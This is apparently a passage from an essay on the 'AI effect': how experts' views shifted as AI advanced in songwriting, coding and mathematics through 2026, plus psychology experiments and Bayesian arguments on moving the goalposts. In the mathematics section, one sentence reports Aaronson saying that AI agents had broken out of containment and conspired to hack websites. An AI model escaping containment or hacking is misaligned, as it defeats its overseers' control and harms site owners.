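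The songwriter Nick Cave's views on AI are unusually well documented. In January 2019, answering a fan's letter, he wrote that AI might be able to write a good song but not a great one, because a great song lets us hear a person going beyond human limits. In January 2023, after fans sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style, he called one of them "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human" and said that songs come out of suffering and data cannot suffer. This was his 2019 position in angrier words, and it was close to Jefferson's in 1949. In August 2025 his friend Andrew Dominik, the film director, showed him a short film he had made for one of Cave's songs, using AI to animate old photographs. Cave wrote that his view of AI as an artistic device had softened and that his mind had, to some extent, been changed. The film that changed it was made by someone he trusted, who was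 plainly the artist and used AI as a tool.

### Coding

In 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. In December 2022 the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many looked right but were wrong. People who said in those years that AI could complete snippets but could not be trusted with a whole program were accurately describing the tools available at the time.

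By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. The best-documented change of mind before then took about three months. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small chatbot-training program that he had written largely by hand. He had tried coding agents on it and found that they hindered him more than they helped, and he said in an interview that autocomplete suited him better. In January 2026 he reported that he had written about 80% of his code himself with autocomplete in November, but that agents were writing about 80% of it by December. He wrote that the agents no longer made simple syntax errors, but still made the conceptual mistakes of a hasty junior programmer.

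Karpathy changed his mind because he used newer versions of the same tools on his own work, not because of a public event. Similarly, professional Go players improved only when they could consult a program themselves.

Work on Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs, answers more directly Stack Overflow's objection that AI code looks right and often isn't. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. De Moura (2026), the language's creator, reports in the talk *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. The converted code passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. One slide quotes a comment that this "was not expected to be possible yet", but doesn't say whose expectation that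 was.

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude had written a new kernel for Lean, called con-leche, and proved it consistent. An expert, Joachim Breitner, supervised Claude heavily, so this is strong evidence about the quality of AI code but weaker evidence about what AI can do unattended. Lean needed sturdier kernels partly because AI agents had become so good at finding flaws in the old one.

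People who are unimpressed by AI coding tools tend to say that writing code was never the hard part. The software engineer Fred Brooks had already argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the difficulty of software lies in specifying, designing and testing it, and much less in expressing the design as code. If he was right, automating the typing should help only a little. But an agent that works for a day on a loosely described task also does some of the designing and testing, so his argument is a weaker reason to dismiss such agents than it was to dismiss Copilot when it completed lines of code.

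### Mathematics

Roger Penrose made the most ambitious claim about what machines lack in mathematics. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that mathematicians see the truth of some statements in a way no computation can reproduce. Later doubts were more modest. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked chatbots for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In September 2024 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, compared working with OpenAI's o1 model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. A year later Willison (2025) quoted Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who had just had help from GPT-5 with a proof. Aaronson thought that AI could get a researcher unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". Tao and Aaronson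 were both describing the models they had used, so later improvements did not contradict what they said.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that if you place *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more such pairs. They add only about 10⁻³⁸ to the exponent of *n*, but any fixed increase in the exponent makes the conjecture false. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, notes that a human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the 10⁻³⁸ to about 0.014. A few days later, in Aaronson (2026), *On hope*, he complained about commenters who insisted that AI had not solved this or any other important problem. He was paraphrasing people who had annoyed him, and we don't know what they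 thought of the problem before May.

### The test that sceptics named in 2006

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The 166-page solution used at least $15 million of computing and built on an approach by two human mathematicians. It set off a dispute about how much credit belonged to whom.

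A week later, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, said that he had been wrong about AI. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems". He wrote that both had now happened, and that his own view was just the sceptical view of 2006 updated for the news. He also mocked the "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, then promise to reconsider everything once it does the next one.

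Aaronson gives an insider's description of moving the goalposts, but the evidence is incomplete because he reconstructed the 2006 remarks from memory, attributed them to nobody in particular, and named no one who was playing the shell game. His own concession is solid evidence because he made it publicly about himself. He wrote that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong*".

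### October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems, of which OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% completely and special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than nine in ten. But the successes included problems that people had devoted their careers to. One was the unique games conjecture, which implies that for a large family of optimisation problems, no fast method can find even a slightly better approximate answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) printed the messages he received that night from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She said the write-up was so bad that nobody could read it without AI help, and she called its central construction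 "some alien craziness". She also thought that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens", and that a simpler proof might still exist.

Within two days, the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts had collected dozens of signed responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu saw that nearly all the major open problems in his field had been solved. He had expected this to happen about a year later, so the release changed his timetable more than his view of what machines could do. He added that some people were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields "were actually not so important", a stage he felt he had already passed.

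Wu's remark is the closest the mathematical record comes to a direct observation of the AI effect, and it is second-hand. The effect could in principle be checked, because mathematicians publish lists of the problems they think matter before anyone solves them, sometimes with prizes attached. Henry Wilton, who was angry about the release, wrote that the value of open problems "is the value we have given them", over decades or centuries. Someone who put a problem on a list in 2015 and called it minor in October 2026 has moved the goalposts, and the list is evidence of the change. Nobody appears to have looked for such cases.

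Roman Sauer called two of the model's solutions deeply creative. Both used one of his own favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He concluded that mathematicians must not "defensively narrow our focus" to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, since that would leave them a shrinking role. Nicholas Williams partly did what Sauer warned against. He wrote that the goal must always be human understanding and that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. But in the same paragraph he conceded that solving problems no longer distinguished a mathematician, and said this made him sad.

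### Checking a proof nobody has read

A sceptic could still ask whether the proofs were right. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained what such code does and does not guarantee. He posed four questions:

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper?
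2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the checker?

The mismatch he had in mind is easy to produce. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Two lines of Lean can look like the same statement but allow zero, and since 0 + 0 = 0, the Lean version is false. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Buzzard expected the rest to hold up, but people hadn't run the tests.

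On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Roughly, the hypothesis is that prime numbers are spread as evenly as if each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime. The count of primes up to *n* then differs from the expected count by not much more than the square root of *n*. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it, including con-leche, the kernel that Claude had written.

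The two events differed in how much humans helped. *No. 035*, a weekly digest on AI in science (Torres, 2026), cites the *Quanta* journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance on the Riemann proof with October's results, most of which came from a single prompt. Someone who wanted to discount the Riemann proof could point to Alpöge's role, but Alpöge said that he had set up the approach and that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

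### What mathematicians said next

Several people said that their expectations had been wrong or that a turning point had come. On 21 November Buzzard introduced a guest post, Taylor (2026), *Lean for the working mathematician*, about how ordinary researchers can now have AI verify their papers. He wrote that if someone had shown it to him in 2024 as a picture of life in 2026, he suspected he would not have believed it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move and expected people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people he did not name had identified in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously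 advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters had estimated that it would come in 2035.

On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, named P versus NP as the next test, promoting it to "Final Boss of the Math We've Cared About". P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Aaronson was not moving the goalposts, because he had already conceded the argument in September and did not make any further concession depend on the new test. He was also sure that mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million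 lines of code and would want to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede turn that dissatisfaction into a definition of proof. They acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard a formal, machine-checkable proof as the gold standard, but suggest that the flood of AI-written ones may lead the field to "articulate a new ideal", in which a proof must be something people can share and understand. On its face, this is a textbook case of moving the goalposts, since the standard would change after machines had met it.

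The emphasis on human understanding predates any notable proof by AI. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston wrote, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. He thought the unease over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. De Toffoli made shareability a requirement in her account of mathematical justification in 2021, before AI had proved anything of note. She has not changed her ideal, though the field may be changing its own under pressure. The word "empty" is the weak point in her article with Duede. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, a mathematician who had spent years proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then..." would have theorems, whether or not anybody understood why.

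Much of the anger that autumn took AI's ability for granted. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release on the ground that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Wilton objected that the company named no authors, bypassed the journals and had not said how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. Gallagher (2026), in *Slow Maths*, writing as head of the French Mathematical Society, compared the use of AI in research to doping, which is a complaint about fairness that only makes sense if the drug works. She also regretted that her profession had been amused, or even flattered, when a foundation put a price on a short list of problems. The Clay Institute has yet to decide whether to pay for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What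 does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

No one knows how common any of these views is. People who send a reaction to a blog within two days are not a representative sample of mathematicians. Hagen (2026) put out an *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that October, but said it was not a rigorous survey. The table lists the clearest cases in all four fields.

| Ability | Earlier claim | Result | Later claim |
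|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Marcus, 2014: a pass shows how easily people are fooled | GPT-4.5 chosen as the human in 73% of games, 2025 | Marcus, 2025: the same. No shift documented |
| Conversation | Hofstadter, 2022: GPT-3 is "cluelessly clueless" | GPT-4, 2023 | Hofstadter, 2023: core beliefs collapsing, but GPT-4's prose still poor. Partial shift |
| Art | Hofstadter, 1979: beautiful music needs a program with emotions | Cope's program, 1990s | Hofstadter, 2001: music or the mind may be shallower than he thought. Shift |
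| Art | Cave, 2019: AI might write a good song, never a great one | ChatGPT lyrics, 2023; Dominik's film, 2025 | Cave, 2025: softer on AI as an artist's tool. No shift documented on AI as a songwriter |
| Coding | Karpathy, October 2025: agents a net hindrance on his project | Newer agents, late 2025 | Karpathy, January 2026: agents write about 80% of his code. Shift |
| Coding | Brooks, 1986: the hard part is specification, design and testing | Agents finish day-long tasks, 2026 | None, as Brooks died in 2022. No shift documented |
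| Mathematics | Aaronson, 2025: AI almost certainly can't yet write a whole research paper | Navier–Stokes, the October papers and the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Aaronson, September 2026: he was wrong about AI's importance. In November he named P versus NP as the next test. Shift |
| Mathematics | Buzzard, as he recalls 2024: would not have believed AI could do this by 2026 | Routine AI verification of research papers, 2026 | Buzzard, November 2026: says so openly. Shift, from memory |
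| Mathematics | De Toffoli, 2021: a proof must be shareable | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | De Toffoli and Duede: an unreadable proof is an empty triumph. No shift documented |
| Mathematics | Wu's unnamed contacts: nothing on record | The October papers, 2026 | The solved problems were not so important. No shift documented, for want of an earlier statement |

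## Do people redefine what is human when machines catch up?

Most of the people quoted so far were experts or public figures who chose to comment, and their reactions may be unusual. Psychologists have tested ordinary people by showing them material about AI and then asking what it means to be human. The results only partly support the idea that people redefine what is human when machines catch up. In the best-known experiments, people who had just read about AI put more weight on traits that machines seem to lack, but no less weight on traits that machines share.

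### Santoro and Monin's experiments

According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford became interested in the subject while AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. According to social identity theory, people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become a rival group, and whether people would protect their sense of being special by changing what they considered essential to being human. They ran five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023 as *The AI Effect*.

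In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of 20 human attributes. They rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. It was large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having a personality.

In the second study, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to the shared attributes, such as logic, but they didn't.

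Santoro and Monin named their result the AI effect, but it is milder than what McCorduck and Tesler described. The critics McCorduck described stopped calling a task "thinking" once a computer could do it. The Stanford participants gave more weight to other attributes without giving less to those machines had matched, so the main prediction of the AI effect, as usually defined, failed.

The other three studies dealt with rival explanations. The third tested whether thinking about any nonhuman thing in human terms, not just AI, makes people dwell on what is special about humans. The fourth tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and obliged them, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the fifth, the researchers dropped the article and only mentioned that AI was advancing. The effect appeared each time. Monin called it a "bump" when he spoke to Simmons,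 who gives no figure for it. It may be small, because experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total can detect differences too slight to matter in daily life.

The participants rated how essential each trait is to being human. These ratings do not measure whether the article changed what participants thought AI could do, how dangerous they thought it was, or what they wanted government to do about it. Someone who rates love as more essential after reading about AI may think the technology is a fraud or that it is about to take over. The experiments also compare two groups of people who had not committed to a test beforehand, so the results cannot show whether anyone moved the goalposts.

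### A different result in China

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, published in 2025, did find the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had expected. It reports three experiments with 920 participants in all, recruited through Credamo, a Chinese survey platform. In the first experiment, 80 people read that machines such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the ability to think and act. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

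People who had read about capable machines gave an average rating of 4.65, compared with 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about primitive machines. The first two averages differ by 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A second experiment with 350 people found a similar drop in ratings of agency, but no change in ratings of emotions, desires and personality.

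The Stanford participants gave higher ratings to the traits that machines lack, while the Chinese participants gave a lower rating to one trait that machines share. Neither group changed its other ratings, so the gap between the two kinds of trait grew in both groups. The difference in results may be due to the country or the date, since Santoro and Monin ran their experiments before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

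The wording of the question seems a more likely explanation. The Chinese participants had to say whether an ability was more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well could answer closer to the robot end of that scale without thinking that planning is any less essential for humans. The answers mix beliefs about robots with beliefs about humans, so they are weaker evidence for the AI effect than they first appear.

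The researchers attribute the drop to "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that the line between humans and machines is disappearing. People who had read about capable machines scored much higher on this measure (*d* = 0.84), and it statistically accounted for some of the drop. In the third experiment, the researchers manipulated the feeling directly and again linked it to lower ratings of agency. These results fit Tesler's idea that people are defending human uniqueness. But one of the three statements in the measure was that robots blur the boundaries between humans and machines, and a person can agree with that without feeling threatened.

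### Essential traits and unique traits

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked participants to rate their own ability to act and to feel, and how unique these abilities are to humans, before and after seeing responses from a language model. Afterwards, participants rated their own abilities higher but thought the abilities less unique to humans. In a summary with the same title, pilyoung reports a sample of 133 people and suggests that the higher self-ratings are a protective reaction.

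This result is compatible with Santoro and Monin's, because a trait can be essential to being human without being unique to humans. A person can think memory is essential to being human and still know that dogs remember things. Jacobs and colleagues asked about uniqueness, which is close to asking what machines can do. Their participants largely conceded that the traits were not unique to humans, and did not look for a new way to exclude machines.

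More surprisingly, they also came to see feeling as less uniquely human, although the scenarios showed ChatGPT answering difficult questions, which is little evidence of emotion. The sample was small, and people who answer the same questions twice may change their answers for reasons unrelated to what they saw in between. A comparison group, like the people who read about trees in Santoro and Monin's study, helps rule that out.

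### What people think machines still lack

Most people are reluctant to attribute feelings to chatbots. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including several kinds of AI. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and they placed the ability of AI systems in general to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT's ability to think much higher, above that of infants and animals but below that of adults. They still rated its ability to feel below that of everything except robots.

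Stone also varied whether a news story described the model in human or computational terms. The wording made no difference to the mental abilities people ascribed to the model. Rodney Brooks attributes the AI effect to machines losing their magic once people figure out how they work. If he is right, people who read the computational version should have given lower ratings. This is only a weak test of his idea, because readers learn very little about how a language model works from a metaphor in a news story.

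Morality was on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctive traits, but people readily extend it to machines. In a pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) told some British participants that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human, and others that experts think it will never be smart in the way we are. The first group expected near-future AI to be more moral than the second group did (3.20 vs. 2.57 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.48). In a second pilot, participants read about OmegaAI, a fictional system that had either identified a promising vaccine or produced nonsense. They rated the successful version as more moral (*d* = 0.63), though nothing in the story concerned its ethics.

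Participants in both pilots still expected the AI to be less moral than an average human. But a story about a smarter machine also made it seem more ethical, which should not have happened if people were simply redefining what is human as whatever machines could not yet do.

### Seeing other people as less human

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five preregistered studies of how human other people seem to someone who has just encountered a machine with apparent emotions. Other people usually seemed slightly less human.

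The proposed explanation is assimilation. When an example seems to belong to a category, people's judgement of the whole category shifts towards that example. For example, thinking about one politician in a scandal makes people trust politicians in general less. People rate an emotional machine as more humanlike than other machines but still well below a person. If they partly think of it as a person, it lowers their view of what people are like.

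| Participants | Emotional machine | Comparison | Difference in the emotional condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, dancing | Atlas doing parkour | More support for giving workers meal-replacement shakes, capsule bedrooms and tracking wristbands (*d* = 0.38) |
| 451 | Atlas dancing | Atlas doing parkour | People in general seemed less human (*d* = 0.32), but the effect reversed if Atlas had superhuman vision |
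| 651 | A therapy program that responds to subtle emotions | A program that summarises survey answers | People in general seemed less human (*d* = 0.21) |
| 280 | An article claiming that AI can "feel" emotions | An article saying that it can't | A random stranger scored 78 out of 100 for humanness, against 83 (*d* = 0.27) |
| 331 | A customer-service assistant that adapts to the caller's emotional needs | An assistant that writes a summary of the customer | A human operator scored 84 out of 100, against 88 (*d* = 0.23) |

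The last two studies also gave people a real choice. In the fourth, participants read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then entered a draw for a $25 gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Among those who had read that AI can feel, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of those who had read that it can't. In the fifth, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer-service staff. About 37% did so after reading about the emotional assistant, compared with about 50% after reading about the other assistant.

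In the second study, the result reversed among participants who also read that Atlas could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. Those who watched it dance rated people in general as *more* human than those who watched it do parkour did (*d* = 0.37). Kim and McGill call this a contrast effect. An extreme example no longer seems to belong to the category, so people compare others with it instead. Similarly, people feel less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, but more athletic after comparing themselves with a less extreme sportsman.

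The third study also included a program that made intricate medical diagnoses. Participants thought it was better at thinking than the survey program but no better at feeling, and it did not change their view of other people. If that holds generally, Deep Blue or a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis should not change people's opinion of one another, but a chatbot that sounds sympathetic might lower it.

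These effects are small, and several only narrowly reached statistical significance. Participants also saw little difference between the two videos, rating Atlas's capacity to feel at only 1.76 out of 7 when it danced and 1.45 when it did parkour. But the effect appeared with robots, software and newspaper-style articles, so a quirk of one video is unlikely to explain it.

Kim and McGill's participants do not seem to have been defending themselves, because accounting for how threatened they felt by the robot did not change the result of the second study. This differs from Santoro and Monin's account, but both effects could occur in one person. After reading about an empathetic machine, someone might decide that love matters more to being human and also think a little less of a stranger on the phone. Kim and McGill suspect that a very lifelike android could alarm people enough to make them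 stress the humanity of others.

### The same picture with a different label

David Cope's anecdote about the professor and the computer's music suggests that a label can change what people hear. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four experiments in which Kobe Millet and colleagues tested this idea. Each participant judged two works by the same kind of maker, one labelled as made by a human and the other as made by AI. In the first experiment, 206 Dutch students listened to two pieces of music by AI, and in the second, 298 UK residents looked at two paintings by humans. Both groups felt less awe at the work labelled as AI-made. In the fourth experiment, which used a set of posters, the 800 participants also found the AI-labelled work less creative and were less inclined to buy it.

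The third experiment bears most directly on the AI effect. Its 404 participants looked at two paintings by an AI system and answered five questions about whether creativity is uniquely human. The whole bias came from people who scored high on that belief. People with high scores again showed a stronger bias in the larger fourth experiment. Millet and colleagues measured the belief but did not try to change it, so people who hold it may differ from others in other ways that explain the result. Someone who already believes that only humans create is also being consistent when she marks down a picture labelled as AI-made, rather than adopting a new standard because the picture was good.

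*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) measured the size of the bias in writing. The researchers showed 556 people passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, along with versions by GPT-4. The passages had no labels, true labels or false ones. The bias towards passages labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points, fairly small by the usual conventions (Cohen's *h*, a counterpart of *d* for percentages, was 0.28).

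Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points in favour of human authors. A language model has no human identity to protect, so it presumably picked up the preference from what people have written. Many human judges may also have absorbed the idea that human art is better, without feeling any threat to their identity.

In the doctoral thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that people prefer human art more strongly when they must choose between two works than when they score each one. Millet and colleagues made people choose, so their results probably look stronger than ratings of single pictures would.

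People also have reasons to value human work that have little to do with intelligence. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a 2026 paper, discusses two. People treat effort as a sign of quality, and they feel that an object keeps something of the person who touched it. The paper also notes that when viewers see AI as a tool, like a brush or a camera, they still credit the person using it, as Nick Cave did with his friend's film.

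### How long the effects last

In all these experiments, participants answered in the same session in which they read the article or saw the machine. Kim and McGill claim only that a brief exposure changes attitudes "at least transiently". Nobody appears to have retested the participants later to see whether they still saw love as more essential or strangers as less human.

Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing outside the laboratory, because people now hear about AI constantly. This is a guess, and the effect could just as plausibly be shrinking. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), he and Santoro ask whether people who use chatbots every day still feel threatened by news of an advance or will get used to it. Repeating the original experiment would not settle the question, because the control group, who read about trees, would also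 have spent years hearing about AI.

The sorting study would be easier to repeat. Before ChatGPT, having a sense of humour and having a personality fell clearly on the human side of Santoro and Monin's list. Another 200 people could rate the same 20 attributes today. If they thought AI was nearly as capable of humour as humans are, a second group could rate how essential humour is to being human. Comparing their ratings with the original ones would show whether humour's importance had fallen.

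## When is it reasonable to move the goalposts?

If people came to rate humour as less essential once machines were funny, the change could be reasonable. They may have learned from the machines' success that humour was never a good sign of whatever they thought set humans apart. Hofstadter reasoned this way in 1996, when he decided after watching Deep Blue that chess didn't require thought after all. Whether such a change is reasonable depends on what the person believed before the machine succeeded, and how firmly.

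### One success, two beliefs

Someone who treats a task as a test of a machine's intelligence is judging two claims. The first (G) is that the machine has general ability, meaning that it can cope with a wide range of problems, including ones nobody prepared it for. The second (B) is that the task requires general ability. A sceptic typically starts out thinking that G is unlikely and B is likely. If the machine does the task, the sceptic can't keep both views, because a machine without general ability can't do a task that requires it.

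An example with invented numbers shows how far each belief should move. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the machine has general ability (G) and a 70% chance that the task requires it (B), and treats the two as independent. She thinks a machine with general ability would succeed 90% of the time. She thinks a machine without it would never succeed if the task requires general ability, and would succeed half the time if it doesn't.

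The machine can then succeed in two ways. It may have general ability and use it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or it may lack general ability and do a task that never required it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.1425. The total probability of success is therefore 0.1875. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of G after a success is the first case's share of that total, 0.045 / 0.1875, or 24%. B can be true only if the machine has general ability, so its new probability is (0.05 × 0.70 × 0.9) / 0.1875, or about 17%.

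A rational observer therefore thinks it nearly five times as likely as before that the machine has general ability. She also stops using the task as a test of general ability, because she puts the odds at about five to one that the task never required it. Someone who heard only that she had dropped the test would accuse her of moving the goalposts.

Now suppose she inspects the machine and finds that it has no general ability. It must then have succeeded in the second way, so B must be false. This is roughly what happened with Deep Blue, which plainly could only play chess. It was reasonable to give up on chess as a test of general intelligence, and people who had believed in the test could not consistently do anything else.

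How impressed an observer should be depends on how much she trusted the test beforehand. The table varies her initial confidence in B and keeps the other numbers the same, including the initial 5% for G.

| B before the success | G after the success | B after the success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

Searle thought a chess machine was no more important than a pocket calculator, so he belongs in the bottom row and had little reason to change his mind. Someone in the top row whose opinion of the machine doesn't improve after the demonstration should explain why, for example by saying what she found when she looked inside it.

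If the machine had failed, the observer who began at 70% should also have changed their beliefs, raising B to 82% and lowering G to below 1%. Anyone who takes each failure as support for a test has to become less confident in that test when a machine succeeds. Ernest Davis's comments on Kasparov's 1996 win did not allow for this.

### Five failed claims out of five

People who have seen several tests of general ability prove unreliable may expect the same of the next one. Suppose five tasks were each said to require general ability, and machines without it did all five. Suppose also that, before seeing these results, an observer thought every success rate for such claims, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. If *s* out of *n* claims have held up, the probability that the next one will is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With none out of five, that is 1/7, or about 14%.

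An observer who gives B a probability of 1/7 instead of 70% should raise her probability for G from 5% to only about 10% after the next success. So learning from experience can make a person hard to impress, even if she feels no threat to human uniqueness.

But the count of five out of five is biased, because people remember failed claims better, especially funny ones. They still quote Piet Hut's prediction that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, but they rarely mention the cautious forecasts that proved correct.

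Tasks that no machine has done yet are a bigger problem. A claim that a task requires general ability fails as soon as a narrow machine does the task, but it is very hard to confirm before a machine with general ability exists. Until then, nearly every settled claim will be a failed one, even if most of the claims ever made are true. If there are five more claims about unsolved tasks, counting them as having held up so far gives 6/12, or one half. That is too generous, since machines will probably do some of those tasks soon. A fair estimate lies between a seventh and a half, but nobody has the complete list of claims needed to calculate it.

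The track record also comes largely from machines that did one thing each. Deep Blue could not play Go, and AlphaGo could not hold a conversation, whereas current language models converse, write programs and prove theorems. An observer can be certain that none of five tasks requires general ability and still learn something when one machine passes all five. If she gives a machine without general ability an even chance at each task, she should expect it to pass all five only about 3% of the time, compared with 59% for a machine with general ability. Seeing one machine pass all five should then raise her G from 5% to about 50%.

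That figure assumes that the five results are independent. If a single shortcut explains all of them, such as the answers appearing in the training data, then five passes provide little more evidence than one, and she should stay below 10%. Much of the current dispute is about how plausible such a shortcut is.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The fullest defence of changing tests is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. He responds directly to McCorduck's complaint about the critics' chorus of "that's not thinking". He argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it. A machine's builders can instead write their own knowledge into it, or give it so much practice that it has met something close to every situation it will face. Chollet calls both methods "buying"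 skill. His example is a table of stored answers that responds to anything new with the answer to the most similar stored case. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

He concluded that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not seen before.

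Proxy tasks work better for people than for machines because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to that work. The correlation doesn't have to hold among machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but can't read a sentence.

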